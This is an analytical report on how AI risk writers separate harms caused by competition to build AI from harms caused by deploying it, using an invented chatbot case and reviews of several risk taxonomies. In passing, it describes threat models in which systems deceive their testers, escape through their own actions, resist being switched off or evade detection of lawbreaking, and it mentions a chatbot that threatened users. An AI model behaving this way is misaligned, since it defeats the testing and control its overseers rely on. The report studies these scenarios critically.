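# Harms from the race to build AI and harms from deploying it: how analysts tell them apart

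## What the two kinds of harm are and how they differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) can hurt people through what a system does or through what somebody does with it. Competition among companies and governments to build the most capable systems first may also cause harm itself. It can push a developer to skip precautions, and it can set states against each other even if no AI system malfunctions. Writers on AI risk distinguish these two kinds of harm in several ways, and some use the same words for different distinctions.

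### An invented case

A company called Alder plans to release a chatbot on 1 June after three months of testing, with the third month set aside for medical questions. In April, Alder's managers learn that a rival, Birch, will launch a similar product in mid-May. They cancel the medical testing and release the chatbot on 1 May. In July, a man asks the chatbot whether he can take a new painkiller with the blood thinner his doctor prescribed. The chatbot replies that the combination is safe. He takes both and spends a week in hospital with internal bleeding.

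The man's injury is a *direct harm*, meaning a harm whose last cause is an AI system's behaviour or someone's use of it. This last cause is called the *proximate cause*, and here it is the wrong answer and the man's reliance on it. (In law, the term carries further conditions that don't apply here.) *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines direct harms in much the same way, as those that result from the use of AI outputs or from the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

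Alder and Birch are in a *race*, meaning a rivalry among companies or states in which each gains by being earlier or more capable than the others. Many authors prefer the term "competitive dynamics". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including competitive dynamics, over three rounds. The description the experts read covers companies and "state-like actors" and ends with "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". That wording makes the bad effect part of the definition. It seems better to define a race without that effect, since whether rivalry makes developers less careful is an empirical question.

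Because Alder cancelled the tests on Birch's account, the man's injury is also a *second-order harm*, a harm that traces back to the competition to build AI. An injury can be both, since "direct" describes the last step before it and "second-order" describes an earlier cause. If Alder had had no rival and had dropped the third month because its testing budget ran out, the injury would have been direct only. A harm can also be second-order without being direct, as when a quarrel between two governments over who leads in AI ends in fighting. Pollution from a power plant that supplies a data centre is neither if no rivalry hurried the construction. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* has a separate heading, "negative externality domains", for harm from the resources that AI consumes and for other harm that AI outputs do not directly cause.

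Alder's release on 1 May was a *deployment* because it made the system available to users outside the company. *Internal use* is use by the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses "deployment" for both, calling them external and internal deployment. Under its definition, an internally deployed system already performs tasks for the organisation that built it, unlike a system still in development. The version that staff use can differ considerably from the one that customers get. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system start training runs or write experimental code.

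### Two opposite senses of "second-order"

Most people who apply the phrase "second-order" to AI use it for the consequences of a harm rather than its causes. The race is among the causes of the man's injury, while the consequences might include lost income for his family or other patients losing trust in online medical advice. The race and the lost income are each one step removed from the injury but have little else in common.

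*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses the downstream sense. Its first-order risks arise from choices in the conception, design and implementation of a system, and concern the ways it can fail. Its second-order risks arise from the consequences of those failures once the system is in use. A practitioner whose system is not vulnerable to a given first-order risk can therefore rule out the associated second-order risk too. Harm from the race can't be ruled out this way. States can fight over the lead in AI even if no system is defective, so an auditor who found no flaws in Alder's product would have learned nothing about that danger.

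Even analysts who focus on the downstream effects of AI systems number those effects differently. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) defines a first-order effect as a system's immediate output, a second-order effect as a longer-term result of its use, and a third-order effect as a broader change that comes from AI's role in society. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday settings, similarly divides effects into primary, secondary and tertiary. Its secondary effects include "AI psychosis", which it attributes to the cumulative pattern of a person's exchanges with a chatbot rather than to any single output. The schemes disagree about unemployment. *Reality Check* lists changes in the workforce among second-order effects, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives mass unemployment from automation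 as an example of a first-order effect and treats the political instability that might follow as a second-order effect.

Chin's paper is also the one that explicitly contrasts harm from the race with harm from use. It examines six catastrophic risks, from biological weapons to environmental damage, and classifies each by "order" among other dimensions. Its summary table lists five of the six as first-order. The exception is geopolitical risk, where the instability comes from the race to develop AI rather than from its deployment or use. The race could heighten tension until almost any event could trigger a war, and the remedies have more to do with managing relations between states than with managing AI systems.

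So the same paper uses both senses. They can just about be reconciled if the race itself counts as the first-order effect and the war as its consequence. But then rivalry takes the place in the chain that mass unemployment had in the other example, and the chain no longer includes the use of AI. The classification is also inconsistent for gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers and people slowly lose their autonomy. Its order is "variable" in the paper's discussion but first in the table.

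"Second-order harm" has no standard definition. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues more generally that existing taxonomies of AI harm tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases and use inconsistent terms. This report uses "second-order harm" only in the upstream sense, for harms that the race to build AI helps cause. Unemployment after wide adoption of AI would therefore qualify if the race had helped cause it, for instance by putting systems on the market years before workers had a chance to retrain, but not merely because it came late.

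### Cause, timing and distance

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether competition or something else caused the harm, whether the harm happened before or after release, and how many causal steps lie between the cause and the injury. A small change to the story of Alder and Birch can change one answer without changing the others.

| Version of the story | Cause | Timing | Steps from cause to injury |
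|---|---|---|---|
| Alder cancels the tests because of Birch, and the man takes both drugs | Competition | After release | Three: cancelled tests, wrong answer, bleeding |
| Alder has no rival and cancels the tests to save money | Cost-cutting | After release | The same three |
| In early April, before Alder has heard of Birch's plans, an employee puts the same question to the untested chatbot and is hurt | Careless internal use | Before release | Two: wrong answer, bleeding |
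| The chatbot works well, so a clinic closes its telephone advice line and the nurses lose their jobs | Cheap automation | After release | Two: closure, lost jobs |
| Alder and Birch sit in hostile states; one state blocks the other's supply of computer chips to protect its lead, and ships exchange fire | Competition | Before either product is out | Three: blockade, clash, deaths, none of them an AI system's behaviour |

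Only the first and last versions are second-order harm, and they differ in both timing and proximate cause. The first two versions differ only in their cause, and a doctor who treated both patients could not tell the cases apart. The third shows that harm before release need not come from the race. If Alder had given the untested chatbot to its staff to keep pace with Birch, only the cause would change. Chin mentions an earlier classification of the pathways to dangerous AI that also treats timing and cause separately, and divides causes into external and internal.

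Causal distance is the least reliable of the three, because the number of steps depends on how much detail an account includes. One could insert a managers' meeting, a signature and a software update between the cancelled tests and the wrong answer. The "second" in "second-order" therefore doesn't count steps. Distance does affect what people pay attention to, however. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step of the chain, and they propose a "structural perspective" that also considers the incentives behind it.

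Whether the race caused a harm is often a matter of degree. The natural check is a *counterfactual test*: would the harm have happened without the competition, all else being the same? Suppose Alder's third month of testing had a 70% chance of catching the error about blood thinners. Then without Birch there is still a 30% chance that the man ends up in hospital. The race made his injury much more likely but was not strictly necessary for it. The answer also depends on why the managers cancelled the tests, which outsiders seldom know. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, makes the related point that competitive pressure often acts through other mechanisms, such as evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment, and is less often a separate initiating event. Anyone who alleges such an effect has to establish it in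 the particular setting.

### Why competition could make a developer less careful

The basic argument is that a company keeps the gain from moving faster, while other people bear much of the cost of an accident. Suppose, hypothetically, that skipping the third month of tests raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and that such an accident would cost society $2 billion, of which Alder would bear $200 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of skipping that month is then 0.02 × $200 million = $4 million for Alder, and 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million for society as a whole, including Alder.

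Alder weighs this against the cost of waiting. With no rival, a month's delay only postpones some sales and costs Alder perhaps $2 million. That is less than $4 million, so Alder runs the tests. If Birch is about to launch, customers will leave for good and the delay costs $10 million. Alder then skips the tests, even though the expected damage to everyone is four times what Alder saves, and part of that saving is only business that Birch would otherwise have won.

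The rival changes Alder's decision here, but with different numbers it might not. If Alder's share of the accident bill were $80 million, its expected cost would be $1.6 million, and it would skip the tests even as a monopolist. If it had to pay the full $2 billion, it would run the tests even with Birch close behind. So there are two separate problems, one that exists whenever a company does not bear the full cost of its accidents and another that exists only when it has a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of how fast companies push the most advanced AI, similarly splits the pressure to race into discounting (the preference for gains that come sooner), the hazard that each developer imposes on others, and a part due to the contest itself.

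Saeri and colleagues describe the same incentive when they discuss who should reduce AI risks. A developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. They call this a collective-action problem, and the label fits because Birch's managers can reason the same way as Alder's. If both companies drop a month of testing, neither gains a lead, and both products are less safe than their makers would have liked.

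*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that for many AI start-ups, the most salient threat to survival is falling behind competitors. Liability for a rare disaster worries them much less, however much harm the disaster would do.

None of this makes carelessness inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. Formal race models and experiments can help estimate how strong the effect is in practice.

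### Where analysts place the race

There are five main positions on how the race relates to the harm that AI does.

- The race is a cause that stands behind other harms, which is how it appears in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective and in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), where "unsafe development races" belong to a tier of social conditions that make dangerous deployments likelier.
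- The race is a risk factor, something that worsens other risks without being a harm itself, as in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which calls it a "risk amplifier", and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).
- The race is a risk category with its own entry in the list, as in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *The AI risk repository* (2024).
- The race is overstated, and ordinary commercial motives explain most of what people blame on it.
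- Racing can reduce harm if a careful developer gets there first, a view that the forum post *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* attributes to laboratories that consider themselves responsible and fear misuse above all, and that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects in the form it takes between rival states.

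## The race as a cause behind other harms

The best argument for treating the race as a risk factor, instead of listing it as a harm, is that each disaster is then counted only once. Suppose, for illustration, that without a race AI would cause 12 serious disasters in a century: 4 from misuse, 6 from malfunctions and 2 from wider social disruption. Suppose also that a race raises each number by half, to 6, 9 and 3. The race then adds 6 disasters, bringing the total to 18. An analyst who also listed those 6 as a fourth entry would get 24, because they are already counted in the other three.

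The race deserves attention even though no disaster is classified under it. By the same figures, ending the race would prevent 6 disasters, as many as a perfect safeguard against misuse would, and nobody would have to predict which kind of disaster was coming next. But the calculation is valid only if every harm the race causes falls under one of the listed kinds. A war between two states over who leads in AI, in which neither side used AI, would not be counted among the 18. Nobody knows the real multiplier either, and it may be close to one in some industries.

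### Looking past the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse partly because of the remedies this suggests. Analysts who look only at the last step before a harm tend to propose ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, and each earlier link is another place to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to consider these earlier links in addition to accidents and misuse.

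They call the earlier links "structure", social scientists' term for the environment and incentives people face, rather than any one person's choices. AI can change these incentives as well as be shaped by them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Europe's railways before the First World War to illustrate how a technology can change incentives. According to one prominent interpretation of the war's origins, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once. A government that hesitated risked facing a neighbour whose army was already at the border, so even leaders who wanted only to defend themselves had a reason to move early. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

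Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after a surprise attack. AI, combined with other new technologies, might let one state process enough data to find another's missiles, submarines and command systems. A state that feared losing its weapons this way would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, even though AI had made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They suggest that AI might similarly affect cyber conflict, by strengthening attackers more than defenders, and markets, by favouring big companies and so encouraging monopoly.

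None of these examples requires a race to build AI. The nuclear example is about how AI affects an existing rivalry once states have the technology, and the market example is about economies of scale. So "structure" is a much broader term than "race", and evidence that structure matters isn't necessarily evidence that the race does.

The race matters mainly through the effect of incentives on how AI is built and used, rather than the effect of AI on incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, partly because they feared looking bad beside competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that such weapons might cause accidents, but he expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from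 their speed. Legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of every company in a country at once, but no higher authority can do the same for states.

To distinguish structural causes from individual conduct, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines a malicious user with better motives or no access to the technology, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more cautious or competent engineer. Either change could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who takes the structural perspective starts by assuming that, in many situations, changing one person or organisation would not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

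This test has no fixed answer for Alder and Birch, the rival chatbot companies in the invented case. Suppose Alder's managers insist on running the medical tests and delay the release planned for June. If their customers wait, Alder's restraint removes most of the danger. If nine in ten sign up with Birch instead, and Birch's chatbot makes the same mistakes about medicines, Alder's restraint protects only the remaining tenth. A risk is therefore structural to the extent that rivals step in for whoever holds back. How far they do so will vary between markets and between pairs of states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that it happens in "many situations" and don't try to measure it.

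Their test also differs from the counterfactual test, which removes the competition. The race helped cause the man's injury, but Alder could have finished testing even with Birch close behind. So the race can help cause a harm that a single company could have prevented.

### Two tiers of risk

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger classify risks by how many causal steps separate them from society mistakenly deploying AI that humanity cannot survive. Tier 1 risks are one step away. Tier 2 risks are two steps away because they are social conditions that generate Tier 1 risks.

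Critch and Krueger have in mind "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of people could then stop or reverse, even if everyone in the group agreed that they should. A system could be prepotent without being cleverer than people at everything. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can destroy a large organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and other conditions, so an unstoppable change to the planet would probably kill them even if the system weren't hostile, unless somebody had taken great care to prevent that. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment.

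A series of yes-or-no questions about the developers sorts each Tier 1 event into exactly one of five types, and the first yes determines the type. Each type describes how the fatal system came into use. The developers' reasons for taking the risk barely affect the sorting, so a race can't be one of the five types.

Critch and Krueger place the race in Tier 2 rather than Tier 1, as "unsafe development races" (Type 2a). The other Tier 2 conditions are economic displacement of people by AI, human enfeeblement through reliance on AI, and failures in public and scientific discussion of the danger. In an unsafe race, two teams each hope to gain wealth or power from having the more successful system, and each takes risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view, even though both may understand the dangers. Critch and Krueger think such a race makes all five Tier 1 types more likely.

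- **Uncoordinated development (Type 1a).** No single team is responsible for the fatal system. In their example, one group deploys a system that manages machine-learning work online, and another group publishes an algorithm that happens to supply an ability the system lacked. The system learns the algorithm and becomes prepotent. Rivals would presumably be less likely than partners to warn each other about such combinations.
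- **Unrecognised prepotence (Type 1b).** The team doesn't realise how powerful its system is, or how powerful it will become after release. Finding out takes staff and time, which a team that is trying to win may prefer to spend on capability.
- **Unrecognised misalignment (Type 1c).** The team knows or suspects that its system is prepotent and wrongly believes that humanity will survive it. Here too, less work on safety means less chance of noticing the mistake, particularly if the system deceives the people who are testing it.
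- **Involuntary deployment (Type 1d).** The team recognises the danger, but the system gets out through an accident, a theft or its own actions. Security measures against this are harder to put in place in a hurry.
- **Voluntary deployment (Type 1e).** The developers release the fatal system on purpose. A military or terrorist group might do this in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

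Critch and Krueger give a specific mechanism only for involuntary and voluntary deployment. For the other three types, they rely on the general point that competing teams may divert resources from safety, and on earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. They present all of this as possibilities that researchers could help prevent, and don't predict that any of it will happen.

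The tiers are also not fully separate. Critch and Krueger put the economic displacement of people in Tier 2, as a condition that could lead to a Tier 1 event. But they also write that an economy of autonomous corporations would itself be a Type 1a risk once it could sustain itself without humans.

War between rivals is harder to classify. Critch and Krueger allow that a human conflict could destroy so much that humanity could no longer survive an AI system already in use. They count this as involuntary deployment. A war over the lead in AI could have that effect, although they don't make the connection. Their scheme covers only extinction through AI, so it would exclude a war that killed everyone without AI being involved.

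### Where current work puts competition

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, uses a similar arrangement for harms ranging from individual injuries to extinction. It divides risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend) and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems. It then adds five "risk amplifiers": race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and the unpredictability of AI progress.

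In their account, racing worsens each category of harm in a different way. It can give bad actors powerful capabilities before adequate security exists. Their example is the spread in 2022 and 2023 of language models that could produce misinformation and malware. Racing also leaves less time for alignment research and safety testing. And it can embed AI in critical infrastructure before society has adapted. For example, financial firms took up algorithmic trading before there were adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to flash crashes.

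These examples don't support the claim equally well. The language models arrived before robust countermeasures, but that alone doesn't show that rivalry determined when they were released. The trading firms were competing to use fast algorithms, not to build the most advanced AI. Their case is evidence about competition among users, which might persist even if a single cautious company developed all AI.

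Accidents are an odd entry in the list of amplifiers, because an accident is itself a harm. Another amplifier, corporate indifference, means selling a product despite knowing that it is dangerous, and it doesn't require a race. Grey and Segerie's examples include Ford, which calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's exploding fuel tank would cost less than a recall. They also say that collective action problems, another of the five amplifiers, often result from competitive pressure. Anyone who estimated an effect for each amplifier and multiplied the estimates would therefore probably count the race more than once.

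Grey and Segerie also discuss the drug industry, where fierce competition to reach the market first has seldom led companies to cut corners on safety. A company that skimps on testing faces rejection by the regulator, enormous liability and serious damage to its reputation, and patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines that others have already shown to be safe. Grey and Segerie argue that AI lacks most of these protections. If they're right, the race doesn't increase harm by a fixed proportion. In the invented century of disasters, rivalry raised every kind of harm by half, but under rules like those for medicines the increase might be much smaller.

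The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control over AI systems; and systemic risks, which are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. It does not list competition as a separate risk, but discusses it in the next chapter, under the heading "Market failures", among ten challenges that make all these risks harder to manage.

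Saeri and colleagues raise the concern that a company that slows down for safety falls behind its rivals. Bengio and colleagues extend the point to governments, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow domestic development if they believe other countries aren't doing the same. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

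Hindering risk management differs somewhat from amplifying risk. If competition does harm only by making companies skimp on precautions, a rule enforcing those precautions would cancel its effect, much as drug regulation seems to. But the rule would solve only part of the problem if competition also brings powerful systems into use before schools, employers and governments can adjust. Bengio and colleagues come close to this second possibility when they note, in discussing human autonomy, that pressure to deploy AI quickly can limit the opportunity to study its long-term effects on how people think and make decisions.

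Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki treat competition both as an influence on other dangers and as a danger with its own place in a formula. The conceptual model in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, gives competition a separate score, alongside scores for autonomous misalignment, misuse and organisational failure. In words, three parts of the model are:

- misuse score = a function of capability, external access, severity of misuse and weakness of safeguards
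- competition score = a function of capability, external access, competitive pressure and weakness of safeguards
- overall score = a function of the misalignment, misuse, organisational and competition scores

Only the competition score includes competitive pressure by name. But all four scores include how weak a company's safeguards are, and if a company responds to the pressure by cutting its evaluations, its safeguards become weaker. The pressure would then raise all four scores, and therefore the overall result, and it would count twice in the competition score.

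Scoring competition separately counts the same danger twice if competition does its damage only by weakening safeguards or widening access. A separate score makes sense if competition could also cause a catastrophe while everything else in the model stayed the same, for example by provoking a war. The Sienickis acknowledge that the pathways overlap, but they don't specify how to combine them or assign numbers to any of the scores. Their model is therefore not evidence that competition deserves its own term, though it does help show what such evidence would be, namely a route from competition to catastrophe that doesn't involve any of the other terms.

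### The quarrel over "accident" and "misuse"

The risk-factor view holds that the race makes other harms worse, and lists of those harms usually begin with accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), who had earlier co-written *ARCHES*, argued in the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that neither word describes how AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In Krueger's view, "accident" absolves the developers by suggesting that nobody could have predicted the outcome, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

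Krueger expects something between accident and misuse. He wrote that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considers reckless deployment the default for any technology that can seriously harm third parties, unless regulation prevents it. He therefore thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. He later added that he objected mainly to presenting accident and misuse as the only two options, and less to the words themselves.

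Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the connotations are reversed when a company releases a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point and a rhetorical reason to avoid the term, but he still thought "structural" was often the better description of reality. He feared that without it, people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

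Shah's objection matters especially for the race because a company can use its rivals as an excuse. Alder's managers might say the market forced them to cancel the medical tests. Birch's launch helps explain their decision, and a regulator who wanted to prevent the next injury would need to know about the launch. But the managers still chose to release a product they hadn't finished testing, and accepting the structural explanation doesn't require anyone to forgive them.

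Much of the thread under Krueger's post is about what "accident" implies in ordinary English. Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, found it bizarre to think the word implies that no one is to blame, and noted that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. He preferred to ask whether an AI system did what its designers intended or something they never wanted.

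Even so, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything, and he gave an example centered on rivalry. Two countries at war each tell an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to help them win, and the fighting between the two systems kills everyone. Each system did what its side asked, and neither side need have been a "bad actor". This is a problem for the simplest version of the risk-factor view. If the list of harms contains only accidents and misuse, the war fits neither category, so the race doesn't make a listed harm more likely in this case. The systemic categories in more recent lists may be wide enough to include such a war, but neither Grey and Segerie nor Bengio and colleagues describe those categories with that case in mind.

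Krueger recommended an earlier forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, as an introduction to the subject. But the post, co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, undercuts his claim that most existential risk is structural. Its main point is that any risk, including accidents and misuse, can be looked at structurally. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural. One can instead ask how important incentives are as a cause of a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. Similarly, in the invented century of disasters, the race accounted for 6 of the 18, but nobody could have identified which 6.

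The post still distinguishes two groups of risks that the structural perspective brings to light. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as competent, well-meaning people gradually handing control to AI systems because there is no other way to stay competitive, economically or militarily. The second is "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as a nuclear war that follows from weakened deterrence.

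In a later comment, the post's main writer had become sceptical of the whole exercise and thought that talk of structural risk mostly added unnecessary and confusing abstraction. The writer argued that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could label a harm misuse if it was mostly malice, an accident if it was mostly incompetence and structural if it was mostly incentives, but it's unclear what "mostly" would mean. Alder's managers had an incentive to hurry and may also have been bad at judging medical risks, and there is no obvious way to work out which contributed more.

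Incentives can also lead to malice or incompetence, so they aren't really an alternative to either. A company may sabotage a competitor because it is losing, or put an inexperienced engineer in charge of testing because it is in a hurry.

Another comment in the thread borrowed a scale from law that avoids this difficulty by leaving incentives out. Its five grades depend on what the person wanted and knew: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (something the person couldn't have been expected to know). If Alder's managers knew that skipping the tests might leave dangerous errors in the chatbot, they were reckless, whether they skipped them because of Birch or because the testing budget had run out. The race could be a cause of harm at any grade, from a government deliberately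 wrecking a rival's data centre to a company's hurried product failing in a way nobody could have foreseen.

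## The race as a category of risk in its own right

Many governments and companies manage danger with a risk register, a table that gives each risk a rating, an owner and a budget. A cause that contributes to several risks but has no row of its own usually gets none of these. Suppose a ministry's register has a row for misuse of AI, whose owner restricts access to dangerous systems, and a row for accidents, whose owner pays for testing. If a race to build AI is making both problems worse, both owners would like it to slow down, but neither is responsible for negotiating with a rival government. Adding a row for the race would give someone that responsibility.

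This argument is about how organisations behave, so it holds even if the race causes harm only through misuse and accidents. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie discuss the race with the other amplifiers under a separate heading, which draws some of the same attention to it without making it a category. Readers will notice the heading, but nobody has to quantify the race or take charge of it.

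### One of four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, makes the race one of four sources of catastrophe, each with its own type of cause:

- **Malicious use** (intentional): people use AI to do large-scale harm on purpose.
- **AI race** (environmental or structural): competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
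- **Organisational risks** (accidental): the complexity of AI and of the organisations that build it leads to accidents.
- **Rogue AIs** (internal): people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that accidents can happen without a race, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely died down. The example is a good reason not to blame every accident on competition, but it doesn't show that a race can cause a catastrophe without the other three sources of risk. The military, corporate and evolutionary mechanisms the paper describes differ a good deal in how much they depend on those sources.

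In a military AI race, weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention can let a government fight without risking its own soldiers, which gives it one less reason to avoid war. AI also speeds up combat, so commanders who can't keep pace hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up combat further. Once both sides retaliate automatically, a false alarm could set off a "flash war" before anyone can intervene. The term recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes, though prices soon recovered.

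Hendrycks and colleagues use hypothetical figures to show why sane leaders might risk extinction. In their example, automating weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, which could lead to extinction, while not automating carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation removed the risk of defeat entirely, leaders would choose it whenever they thought losing control was less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). Someone who cared equally about both countries would weigh the risks differently, because one side's defeat is the other's victory, whereas extinction is a loss for everyone. If both sides automate, neither gains much of an advantage and both face the added risk.

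The corporate mechanism includes pressure to release products early. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race had begun and that the company would move fast. Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users. The mechanism also includes pressure on ordinary businesses to replace their staff with AI, since those that don't will have higher costs than competitors that do. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could lead to mass unemployment and eventually to "enfeeblement", in which people depend on AI so completely that they forget how to run their own affairs. This second pressure comes from competition among businesses that use AI, and the race to build AI affects it only by supplying better systems sooner.

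The evolutionary mechanism generalises from the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the biologist Richard Lewontin's account, in which natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ, developers base new models on successful old ones, and customers adopt some systems more widely than others. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this process favours systems that make themselves hard to replace or switch off. A system that follows the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may outperform it. Over time, the economy could fill with systems that nobody would have chosen deliberately, and people could lose control without any single bad decision.

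The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because of how Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "selfish". They count a system as behaving selfishly if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a person. On that definition, the claim that selection favours selfish AI means little more than that businesses will buy labour-saving machines. Deceiving its owners, by contrast, gives a system an advantage only while owners, customers and regulators are bad at detecting the deception or don't care about it.

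The evolutionary mechanism, in which competition slowly displaces people, makes the strongest case for a separate category. An analyst who looked only at the last step would call the paper's flash war an accident, because a military system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. The same is true of harm from a chatbot that a company releases too early. Slow displacement, however, does not require anyone to misuse AI or any system to malfunction or rebel. If it can happen, it fits only in the race category.

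Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their four sources of risk are independent. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, a system leaks, and somebody uses it maliciously. Three of the four sources contribute to that catastrophe, and the race is the furthest from the harm, although the paper's conclusion calls all four "proximate causes". The overlap isn't a problem as long as nobody attaches numbers to the categories. But it makes it hard to assess one of the paper's boldest claims, that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. If every leak or loss of control that a race contributed to is attributed to the race, the race will rank first almost automatically.

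### A row in the MIT repository

*The AI risk repository* is a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions compiled from existing lists of AI risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers gathered 17,288 records through searches and experts' suggestions, and screened 7,945 of them using software that learns which records are likely to be relevant and indicates when to stop. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Further suggestions from experts, up to December 2025, added the other 31.

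Slattery and colleagues then sorted the risks in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Their Domain Taxonomy groups risks by the kind of hazard or harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. They built each taxonomy by trying to fit the risks into an existing classification and revising it until it could hold all the relevant ones.

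| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Mass disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
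| 5. Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from many interacting AI systems |

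Subdomain 6.4, "Competitive dynamics", covers the race. Its definition, which the 272 experts later read, includes the increased risk of unsafe releases. The harm comes from those releases, and most of the ways a release can be unsafe already have their own subdomains. If a developer skips its safety tests to beat a rival and its product then fails, that could be classified under either competitive dynamics or lack of robustness. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains aren't mutually exclusive, and they haven't yet tested whether independent users would classify the same risk the same way.

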